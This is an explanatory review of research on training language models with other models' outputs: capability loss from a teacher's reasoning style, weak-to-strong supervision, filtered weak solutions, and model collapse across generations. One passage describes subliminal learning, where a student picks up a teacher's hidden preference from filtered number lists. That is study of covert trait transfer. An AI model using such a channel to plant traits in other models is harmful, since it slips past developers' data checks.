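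## Does training on another model's outputs make a strong model weaker?

Fine-tuning a strong model on another model's answers can make it worse at problems that need long reasoning, even when the other model is stronger. Most of the loss usually disappears after a little more training on text the model wrote itself, so the model had mostly kept the ability. Weaker models' outputs can improve a strong model if a developer keeps only the correct ones, or trains the strong model on the difference between better and worse ones.

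### Which scores fall

In May 2026, researchers tested off-model fine-tuning by training each student model on a teacher model's answers to general chat requests. The students included Qwen and Llama models and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave each student four tests of 200 questions.

Scores mostly held up on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a length limit, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Some students did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems, though the size of the drop varied a lot between student-teacher pairs. An MMLU answer takes a single token, while the mathematics problems take long chains of reasoning, and the drops were larger on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference,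 so the drops didn't come from copying bad mathematics.

Models commonly lose some general ability after any fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average as models improved at the tasks they were trained on. The loss also depends on how the model is trained. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that making smaller changes to the weights at each step avoids much of it, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that scores can dip early in training on long reasoning and later rise above their starting level. To tell whether the teacher's text caused a loss, we therefore need to compare it with the student's own text under the same training.

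In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) compared training a student model, Qwen3.5-4B, on its own writing with training it on GPT-4.1's. They took answers by GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrite them. Before training, the student scored about 73% to 74% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites and 57% to 60% after training on GPT-4.1's. Training itself therefore lowered the score by about 5 points, and using another model's writing lowered it by roughly 10 more.

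Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 did about as much harm as GPT-4.1's. But rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's family, did no more harm than the student's own rewrites. The teacher's similarity to the student seems to matter more here than how strong the teacher is.

The effect didn't appear on every test. On MMLU, de la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between the student's rewrites and GPT-4.1's, which agrees with the May results. Mathematics scores fell by similar amounts regardless of the text's source, which conflicts with the May results.

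Part of the GPQA loss came from attempts that ended without a readable final answer. In one run, Qwen3-32B gave a readable final answer in 98% of attempts before training on Claude Opus's reasoning, but in only about 71% afterward. Allowing longer outputs didn't help. The trained model also did worse than the original on the questions it did finish.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is that source inference also occurs in training. A student could infer a teacher's ability from its chat answers and learn to perform at that level. But answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the Qwen models' mathematics scores, although both teachers are stronger than the students. The researchers fitted a line relating the loss to the difference in ability. It predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally able, and reached zero only when the teacher outscored the student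 by about 13 points. Weaker teachers did tend to do more harm, but the Llama models accounted for most of that pattern. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

In the May experiments, the student's perplexity on a text, which measures how improbable the text is to the model, was only weakly related to how much ability the student lost by training on it. Lists of three-digit numbers from a teacher had higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm. This is some evidence against the explanation that the student gets weaker because it has to change too much to fit improbable text.

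De la Fuente and Conmy's results fit this explanation better. Among their teachers, the less probable the text was under the student model, the more harm it did. When they trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's text but ignored the 5% of tokens least probable under the original model, it scored 63% on GPQA instead of 48%. Those tokens may be where Claude's reasoning differs most from Qwen's. A list of numbers can be just as improbable without teaching the student anything about how to reason, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

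A third possibility is that unfamiliar text disturbs the weights at random, which should make the student worse everywhere. The May researchers tested this by training students on an equal mix of their own answers and a teacher's, with a different mode tag in the prompt for each. At test time, the students did worse under the teacher's tag but not under their own. Both results came from the same weights, so the training had not caused general damage.

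The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and isn't good at using it. By style they mean habits such as how a model breaks up a problem, lays out its steps and checks them. For example, Qwen models normally format their mathematics carefully, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's chat answers. Reinforcement learning had taught each student to solve problems in its own style, and the student had little practice with other styles.

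Several tests support this explanation:

- Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first. Training them on a teacher's answers with reasoning off, then switching it on for the test, caused less harm. The teacher's style never reached the reasoning.
- The researchers gave a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers the opening of a solution by the original Qwen. Its score rose much faster than Llama models' scores did with the same openings. The Llama comparison matters because a good opening could help any model.
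- During training, they put samples of the teacher's answers in the context, so that the student could imitate the teacher without changing its default style. They removed the samples for the test. This reduced the harm in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but did less for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. Samples from a different model never helped.

The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak by itself. The mode-tag result would also fit source inference, because a student could learn to write as a weak author under one tag and as itself under the other. The harm from stronger teachers is the best reason to prefer the style explanation. "Style" must mean more than tone, because students trained on their own answers rewritten in a pirate's voice lost almost no performance except on IFEval, which penalises pirate talk directly. Nobody has yet identified which reasoning habits cause the harm.

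### How much of the loss comes back

The May researchers further trained the damaged students on chat answers the students had written before training on the teacher's outputs. This usually restored their mathematics scores quickly. As in Zheng and colleagues' retraining test, the students must have kept their mathematical ability, since training on ordinary chat answers can't teach a model to solve olympiad problems.

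A developer can also mix the student's own writing into the training data from the start. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 examples by Claude Opus on a philosophical theme, plus 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, which made up about 23% of the total.

| Training data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Claude's examples | 48% |
| Claude's examples, ignoring the most surprising 5% of tokens | 63% |
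| Qwen's own examples on the same theme | 61% |
| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's unrelated answers | 69% |

The scores come from different test sessions, so differences of a few points mean little. But a separate control shows that it matters which model wrote the added answers. The trained model scored 71.7% when Qwen answered the unrelated requests and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet answered the same ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

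Recovery wasn't always complete. In the May experiments, allowing a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed its gap with the original model but didn't close it. Reinforcement learning helped only some student models.

Most of these runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Such a small change might be able to hide abilities but not erase them. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, Qwen still recovered fully, but Llama-3.3-70B did not. Llama's scores were also low under both mode tags, possibly because it couldn't easily distinguish its own answers from those of its smaller relative. Llama may therefore have some lasting damage, or the right way to restore it may be unknown.

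### Whose style does the student learn?

Style passes from teacher to student more easily than knowledge does. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the largest model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Its answers had become confident and well organised, but it got little or no closer to ChatGPT on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its accuracy on factual questions fell as it trained on more conversations. Training on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test did help a lot, so the teacher's knowledge can pass to the student if the training data contains it.

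If an unfamiliar style causes the loss, a developer might ask the teacher to write like the student. Experiments from August 2026 suggest that this would only partly work. Researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 1,000 requests while imitating one of the others, and trained three open models on the results. They then used a classifier to judge which of the three teachers a text most resembled. (It was right about 82% of the time on the teachers' normal answers.)

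Imitation moved the teachers' answers about 14 percentage points towards the imitated model on the classifier's scale, and the students' later writing moved about 11 points the same way. But in 35 of the 36 cases, the students' writing most resembled the model that had written the data. When asked who they were, the students were no more likely to name the imitated model than if the teacher had written normally.

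The August experiments didn't test mathematics or reasoning, so we don't know whether partial imitation would protect a student's scores. There is better evidence for having the student rewrite the teacher's answers, since de la Fuente and Conmy measured a much smaller loss that way.

### Learning a task from a weak teacher's labels

A more hopeful case comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which studied whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. To simulate this, the team trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. As in the handoff studies, they measured the share of a gap recovered, in this case the gap between the small model's score and the larger model's score when trained on correct labels.

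Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% with a teacher close to their own strength and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. Students usually recovered only about 10% when learning to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

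A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the knowledge the task requires. The teacher's labels mainly need to identify the task, and they can do that if they are right most of the time. The teacher's mistakes also seem hard to learn. Larger students reproduced them less often than smaller students, even though they have more capacity to memorise them.

With enough training, the student would still learn to copy the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the teacher was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

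Also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher, produced a bigger improvement. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in strength.

These students did worse with the weak teacher's labels than they would have with correct ones. But they were models fresh from pretraining, which had much to gain from learning what the task was, not finished assistants that could already do it well. Weak labels can teach today's assistants less, and can damage more of their existing ability.

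### Many cheap solutions, with the wrong ones removed

A weak model's solutions can be better training data than a strong model's if they take less compute to generate and a developer can check them. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared Gemma2-9B with Gemma2-27B. The smaller model has a third as many parameters, so it can write about three solutions with the compute the larger model needs for one.

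Suppose the strong model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the weak one in 15%. The chance that at least one of three weak attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ = 0.386

which beats the strong model's single attempt. If the weak model's success rate were only 10%, the figure would be 27%, and the strong model would be the better choice.

Bansal and colleagues generated 30 solutions per problem with the weak model and 10 with the strong one, then kept those with the right final answer. On competition mathematics problems, the weak model's data covered 6% more problems and contained 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem. In a check by hand, it also had 7% more solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

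They then fine-tuned Gemma2-27B on each set. It did 4.3% better, in relative terms, when trained on the weak model's solutions than on its own, and 5.8% better when both models wrote a tenth as many solutions. Its correct answers contained bad reasoning no more often than when it trained on its own solutions, even though the weak model's data contained more of it. So a student model does not necessarily repeat errors that appear in a minority of its training examples.

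This advantage depends on having more solutions from the weak model and on checking their answers. With equal numbers of solutions from each model, the weak model's data gave worse results. When the answers weren't checked, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and the strong model's data was slightly better. Gemini 1.5 Flash's unchecked solutions beat Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but Flash could write 35 solutions for the price of one from Pro. The two smaller students learned more from 5 unchecked solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more bad ones.

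The comparison also measures how much value for money two kinds of training data give. It doesn't show that a strong model with plenty of its own checked solutions would improve by also training on a weak model's solutions.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained the same strong models in two ways on pairs of answers from older, weaker models, and only one of the two methods did harm. In each pair, one answer was better than the other. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the strong model to reproduce the better answer. Preference tuning trained it to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

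| Student and training | MMLU | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no further training | 62.9 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the better weak answers | 61.8 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| Preference-tuned on the weak pairs | 64.0 | 22.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 71.8 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the better weak answers | 65.7 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
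| Preference-tuned on the weak pairs | 72.0 | 26.3 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered the larger student's score by 7.8 points on average and the smaller one's by 3.8, as we'd expect if the more capable student has more ability to lose. The experiment had no comparison set of strong answers in an equally unfamiliar style, so part of the loss may come from the style or from fine-tuning in general. In a separate test on other prompts, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on its own answers lowered its average by 1.2 points.

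A toy experiment shows how preference tuning can push a model past its examples. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. But training it to prefer three sections over two raised the number to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Training it to prefer two over three reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing. The model had learned to write more sections rather than to write three. The jump to 81.1 also shows a risk of training on such pairs, which set no upper limit on the number of sections.

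Geng and colleagues prove a version of this idea for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let *a* be how closely a classifier's direction matches the correct one, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. A student with match *a*₀ can improve by preferring the labels of a teacher with match *a*₁ over those of a worse teacher with match *a*₂ if

(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₀²) − *n* > 0

*n* measures how much the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's. Suppose the student's match is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, which correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve as long as *n* is below 0.072. When a classifier has many inputs, unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out and *n* is close to zero, but *n* could be large if all three models share the same misconception.

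In a more realistic test, the researchers preference-tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers, one from Qwen2.5-3B and the other from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its average on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tuning it instead on the original developers' data, which relied on much stronger models, raised the average to 63.0.

The better teacher wasn't really weak here, however. It averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, and scored 63.1 on a mathematics test where the student scored 31.2. A fairer example is school mathematics with answers from two small Llama models. Training on those answers raised the student's score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better Llama model scored 75.7. Answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averaged 11.4 points below the student, still helped when paired with worse answers, but only by 2.1 points.

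### Can a trait pass through unrelated text?

Checking a teacher's answers removes the errors a developer can see, but this isn't always enough. Li and Goyal found that students trained on a teacher's correct solutions still pick up its poor recovery. Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which a student acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment, which dates from 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names "cat" as its favourite animal more often than it did before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight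 Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, although some effects differed in size.

The student and teacher have to share a base model, with the same weights before the teacher is given the trait and the student is fine-tuned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that students with a different base don't learn the trait. A likely reason is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. In a student with the same weights, the change that best reproduces those picks may also make "cat" more likely. In a different model, numbers and cats are connected differently, so learning the same numbers probably doesn't make "cat" more likely.

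The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank, which limits the size of the addition that training can make to the weights. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training with a teacher that had a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Removing the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training also nearly eliminated the effect at rank 32, reducing the rate to 12.9%. But the original experiments also produced subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, whose method isn't public, so the effect may not be limited to LoRA.

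These experiments transferred preferences, and a lack of skill may not transfer the same way. In the May experiments, number lists from Llama-3.1-8B did little harm to students' mathematics, but students with a different base model wouldn't be expected to learn from them subliminally. A better test would be to make one copy of a model worse at mathematics, train an undamaged copy on number lists from the first, and check whether the second copy's scores fall.

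## What happens when each generation is trained on the last one's outputs?

As model-written text spreads, each new model could learn from the previous one's outputs. If each generation trains only on those outputs, rare cases disappear first and quality falls over time. If developers instead keep the original data and add the outputs to it, the average error stays limited in most cases researchers have tested. Some definitions of model collapse include this second result, while others don't.

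### A chain of small language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They took OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each one, and fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations. They ran the chain five times.

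Each generation's perplexity was measured on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real articles and 34 after.

In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on no original text. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to interpret because the first model averaged 34. In an earlier version of the paper's plot, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025, *Position*) saw perplexity rise and then settle at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That range is consistent with a rise from 20 to 28 (40%), but not with a rise of 20 to 28 points from 34 (59% to 82%). On either reading, the later models still did much better than OPT before fine-tuning.

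In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The text got worse in ways that the average doesn't show. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled but relevant continuation. By generation 9, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

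Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how likely the later models' text was. Over the generations, more of the text was very likely by this measure, but some of it was text the first model would never have produced. The researchers call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

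Some of the lost variety probably comes from how the researchers generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking one at random, so even a perfect model would have left out unusual phrasing. They also tested whether repeated phrases were the cause by penalising repetition during generation, but that made the later models worse, with about twice the original perplexity.

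### Why variety shrinks without any bad text

A chain can lose rare cases even if every model copies the proportions in its training data exactly, because a limited sample leaves some things out. If one kind of sentence makes up a thousandth of all sentences, the chance that it is missing from a sample of 1,000 is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose each model can only repeat kinds of sentence it saw in training. If one kind is missing from a model's outputs, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it never comes back. After enough rounds, only one kind is left. Real models generalise, so they can write sentences they haven't seen. This means a missing kind can return, but it also lets models introduce errors of their own.

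The normal distribution (the bell curve) shows how fast variety can shrink. Take *n* random samples from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², fit a new normal distribution to them, take *n* samples from that, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample average *x̄* as its mean. Its variance *s*² is the average squared distance of the samples from *x̄*, which we can rewrite as

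*s*² = average of (*x* − *μ*)² − (*x̄* − *μ*)²

The first term has an expected value of *σ*². The second is the squared error of the sample average, with an expected value of *σ*²/*n*. So one round of fitting gives

E[*s*²] = *σ*² − *σ*²/*n* = *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)

The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fit slightly underestimates the variance. The next round starts from this smaller variance and shrinks it by the same factor on average. After *t* rounds,

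E[*s*²ₜ] = *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds on average. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance raise the average. But with a million samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99.99% of the original.

Correcting the underestimate doesn't prevent the collapse. If we divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, the expected variance stays at *σ*², but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one round of each would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. So after many rounds, the variance has shrunk in most runs but grown enough in a few to keep the average constant.

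Their theorem also shows that the expected squared distance between the fitted distribution and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the fitted mean drifting away, not from the loss of variance. It also depends on how the variance is estimated. With the corrected variance, the expected squared drift after *t* rounds is *tσ*²/*n*, which has no limit. With the maximum-likelihood fit, the drift slows as the variance shrinks, and its expected square never exceeds *σ*². Both are equally reasonable ways to fit a bell curve, and variety disappears with both.

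### Replacing old data or adding to it

In these chains, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In practice, training a new model doesn't delete the older text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this "replace" regime with an "accumulate" regime, in which each generation's outputs are added to all the earlier data, including the original.

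Their theoretical result uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns the weights from *T* real examples, whose answers include random noise with variance *σ*². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. The test error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the true weights. For the first model, it is

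*E*₁ = *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

In the replace regime, each round adds its own noise to everything the model has already inherited, so the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*₁. In the accumulate regime, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore changes the weights by only 1/*i* as much, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error:

*E*ₙ = *E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

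This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is a control in which all the data comes from the latest model, but the dataset grows as fast as in the accumulate regime.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing data set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
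| No limit | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

More data slows the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and equally variable, and that every round reuses them. It requires independent noise of constant size, at least two more examples per round than there are inputs, and equal amounts of new data in every round. It also assumes that nobody filters the outputs or adds new real data. Most of these assumptions don't hold for language models, so the 1.64 isn't a prediction for them. The general reason for the limit is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

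The bell curve behaves similarly. In a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2026) calculates the expected variance when each round adds *M* samples to the existing ones. Round *i* multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*Mi*²), so it soon almost stops shrinking. With 100 samples per round, it never falls below about 98% of the original, whereas replacing the data each round left 37% after 100 rounds.

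Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on small language models with 9 to 126 million parameters, training a new model from scratch in each generation. The data was TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table shows test loss (the logarithm of perplexity), where lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
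|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, cautious sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| The same, with three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Every model got worse when new outputs replaced the earlier training data, but improved slightly when the outputs were added to it. For the first GPT-2 model, ten generations of replacement raised perplexity from about 6 to 18. When outputs replaced the data, cautious sampling, which favours likely words, did far more damage. This supports the suspicion that beam search worsened the results for OPT.

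The improvement with accumulated data may simply come from more training, because a larger data set means more training steps. With a fifth of the stories, repeating the real ones helped more than adding model-written ones. Three passes through the original data lowered the loss to 1.99, while one pass through the original data plus three synthetic batches lowered it only to 2.28.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of the "real" stories. The experiment shows that tiny models can learn from much stronger models' text without harm, as long as that text stays in the training data. It is weaker evidence about human writing, which has many more rare cases that could be lost.

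A test with pictures of faces gave a less reassuring result. With accumulated data, the test error kept rising slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model could still reconstruct glasses and hats in photos that contained them, so it had evidently kept the ability to represent them but rarely used it when generating new faces.

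### Can 1% of synthetic data stop progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even as little as 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This seems to contradict the accumulation result.

They also use linear regression, but train just one model on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than inputs, the test error is approximately

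*E* ≈ *σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers is from the true one. The first term falls towards zero as *n* grows. The second doesn't depend on *n*, so adding more data with the same synthetic share can't reduce the error below it.

At a share of 1%, this minimum is only 0.0001 × *c*². The table shows when the minimum starts to matter for 100 inputs, noise with a variance of 1, and poor synthetic data with *c*² = 1.

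| Training examples | Error with real data only | Error with 1% synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |

The synthetic data raises the error by 1% with 10,000 examples and makes it about 100 times higher with 100 million, although the error is tiny in both cases. If half the data were synthetic, the minimum error would be 0.25, and the error would level off well before 10,000 examples.

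The accumulate result is compatible with this one because the two rely on different comparisons. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each generation with the first model and find that the error stays bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model with one that had the same amount of real data and ask whether extra data still helps. In the accumulate regime, the tenth model has one real batch and nine synthetic ones, and its error is 1.55 times the first model's. If all ten batches were real, its error would be about a tenth of the first model's.

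The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on simple stories mixed with a similar model's imitations of them. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually but didn't observe this.

Training on synthetic data can also harm larger models more than smaller ones. In one experiment using only synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion training tokens, but worse beyond about 30 billion. A larger model can fit the synthetic data more closely, including its faults.

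In larger pretraining experiments, the effect depended on the kind of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on rephrased human text mixed with ordinary text didn't harm performance. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often did, even when mixed with a large share of human text. In the formula's terms, rephrased text probably has a smaller *c*² because most of its content still comes from people. So although 1% of synthetic data can set a limit in theory, that result doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular 1%.

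### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Some concern rising error, others concern the loss of variety or rare cases, and one concerns the value of extra data. The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper and as proof of its absence in another. The table applies five of the definitions to data accumulation.

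| A model has collapsed if | Does accumulation lead to this? |
|---|---|
| Its error grows without limit over the generations | No, in the regression proof |
| Its error is at all higher than with real data alone | Yes, in the regression proof |
| Its variety shrinks towards zero | No, in the bell-curve calculation |
| Extra data improves it less than real data would | Yes, in the regression proof |
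| It stops producing rare cases | Apparently, for glasses in the face experiment |

Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse. An earlier study added synthetic pictures to a fixed set of real faces, and its image model's error doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

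The OPT experiment is just as ambiguous. It meets one definition of collapse, because strange text appeared that the first model would never have written. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it doesn't meet two others, because perplexity plateaued instead of growing without limit, and a shift towards more probable text isn't the same as different kinds of text merging.

Problems also appear sooner under some definitions than others. In the chain of sampled sentences, the expected number of generations until only one kind remains grows in proportion to the sample size and the variety of the original. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with roughly the amount of public text that exists, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But a sentence that occurs about once per sample has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. Total collapse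 is therefore a poor measure of the danger to rare knowledge, and the researchers also expect some rare cases to be lost.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally considered irreversible, with recovery "nearly impossible". This is true if the original data has been discarded, because retraining on the latest outputs can't restore a fact they no longer contain. A developer who still has the original data can train another model on it. The earlier tests for hidden ability, in which brief retraining restores a skill, are less likely to work here, because a model trained from scratch on the latest outputs may never have seen the missing fact.

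### Fresh data and networks of models

Most of these studies use a fixed stock of real data. People keep adding new text to the web, but a developer often can't tell it from a model's. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case by repeatedly fitting a bell curve. Each round adds new samples, some from the true distribution and some from the latest fit, and the next fit treats them all alike.

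The fit eventually reaches the truth if and only if this sum over all rounds *t* is infinite:

Σ (real share of batch *t*) × (batch *t*'s share of all data so far)

With batches of equal size, the second factor falls roughly as 1/*t*. The sum of 1/*t* is infinite, so any constant real share is enough, even 1%. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it shrinks very slowly, such as 1/ln(*t*). If it shrinks as fast as 1/√*t*, the sum of the products of the two factors is finite and some error always remains.

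But "eventually" can mean a very long time. With real data alone, halving the expected squared error of the mean takes twice as much data. If synthetic samples make up less than half of each batch, the error is always higher but falls at the same rate. If they make up 90%, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, so in practice the model has stopped improving.

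This also shows how useful it would be to identify the synthetic samples. In a pool of a million samples with 90% to 95% synthetic data in each batch, the mixture was only about a thousandth as useful as its real samples would have been alone. An experiment with an image model mostly agreed with the theory, but when most new images were synthetic, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

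In Turgeman and Tirer's theory, the error falls to zero even with a constant share of synthetic data, which seems to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*. But their synthetic samples come from the latest fit, so the samples become more accurate as the fit improves. In the formula with *p*²*c*², the synthetic data keeps the same fault however much of it there is. Text from an old, weak model that nobody updates is more like the second case, so the fault may not fade on its own when a strong model trains on that text.

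Models also learn from models other than their own predecessors. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's outputs. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

Four hypothetical companies retrain their models every year. A trains on new human text, B only on A's outputs, C only on its own model's outputs, and D on both human text and C's outputs. Under the paper's conditions, A and B don't collapse, because human text reaches A directly and B through A. C collapses because no outside data corrects its errors. D also collapses, despite getting human text every year, because C's growing errors keep entering its training data.

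Besides humans, Wu and colleagues count a model that nobody retrains as a stable source, because its errors stay the same instead of growing. This fits with distillation, where a student can learn well from purely synthetic answers. The paper's proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators, and its experiments use simulated data and small image sets. We therefore can't tell from them how much of C's output would noticeably harm a language model at D.

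All of these models leave out selection. Ott notes that developers test a new model before release and are unlikely to adopt one that is worse than the last, and that people mostly publish text from the better models. (The next section looks at filtering and real training data.)

### Is a model that reads its own long answer doing the same thing?

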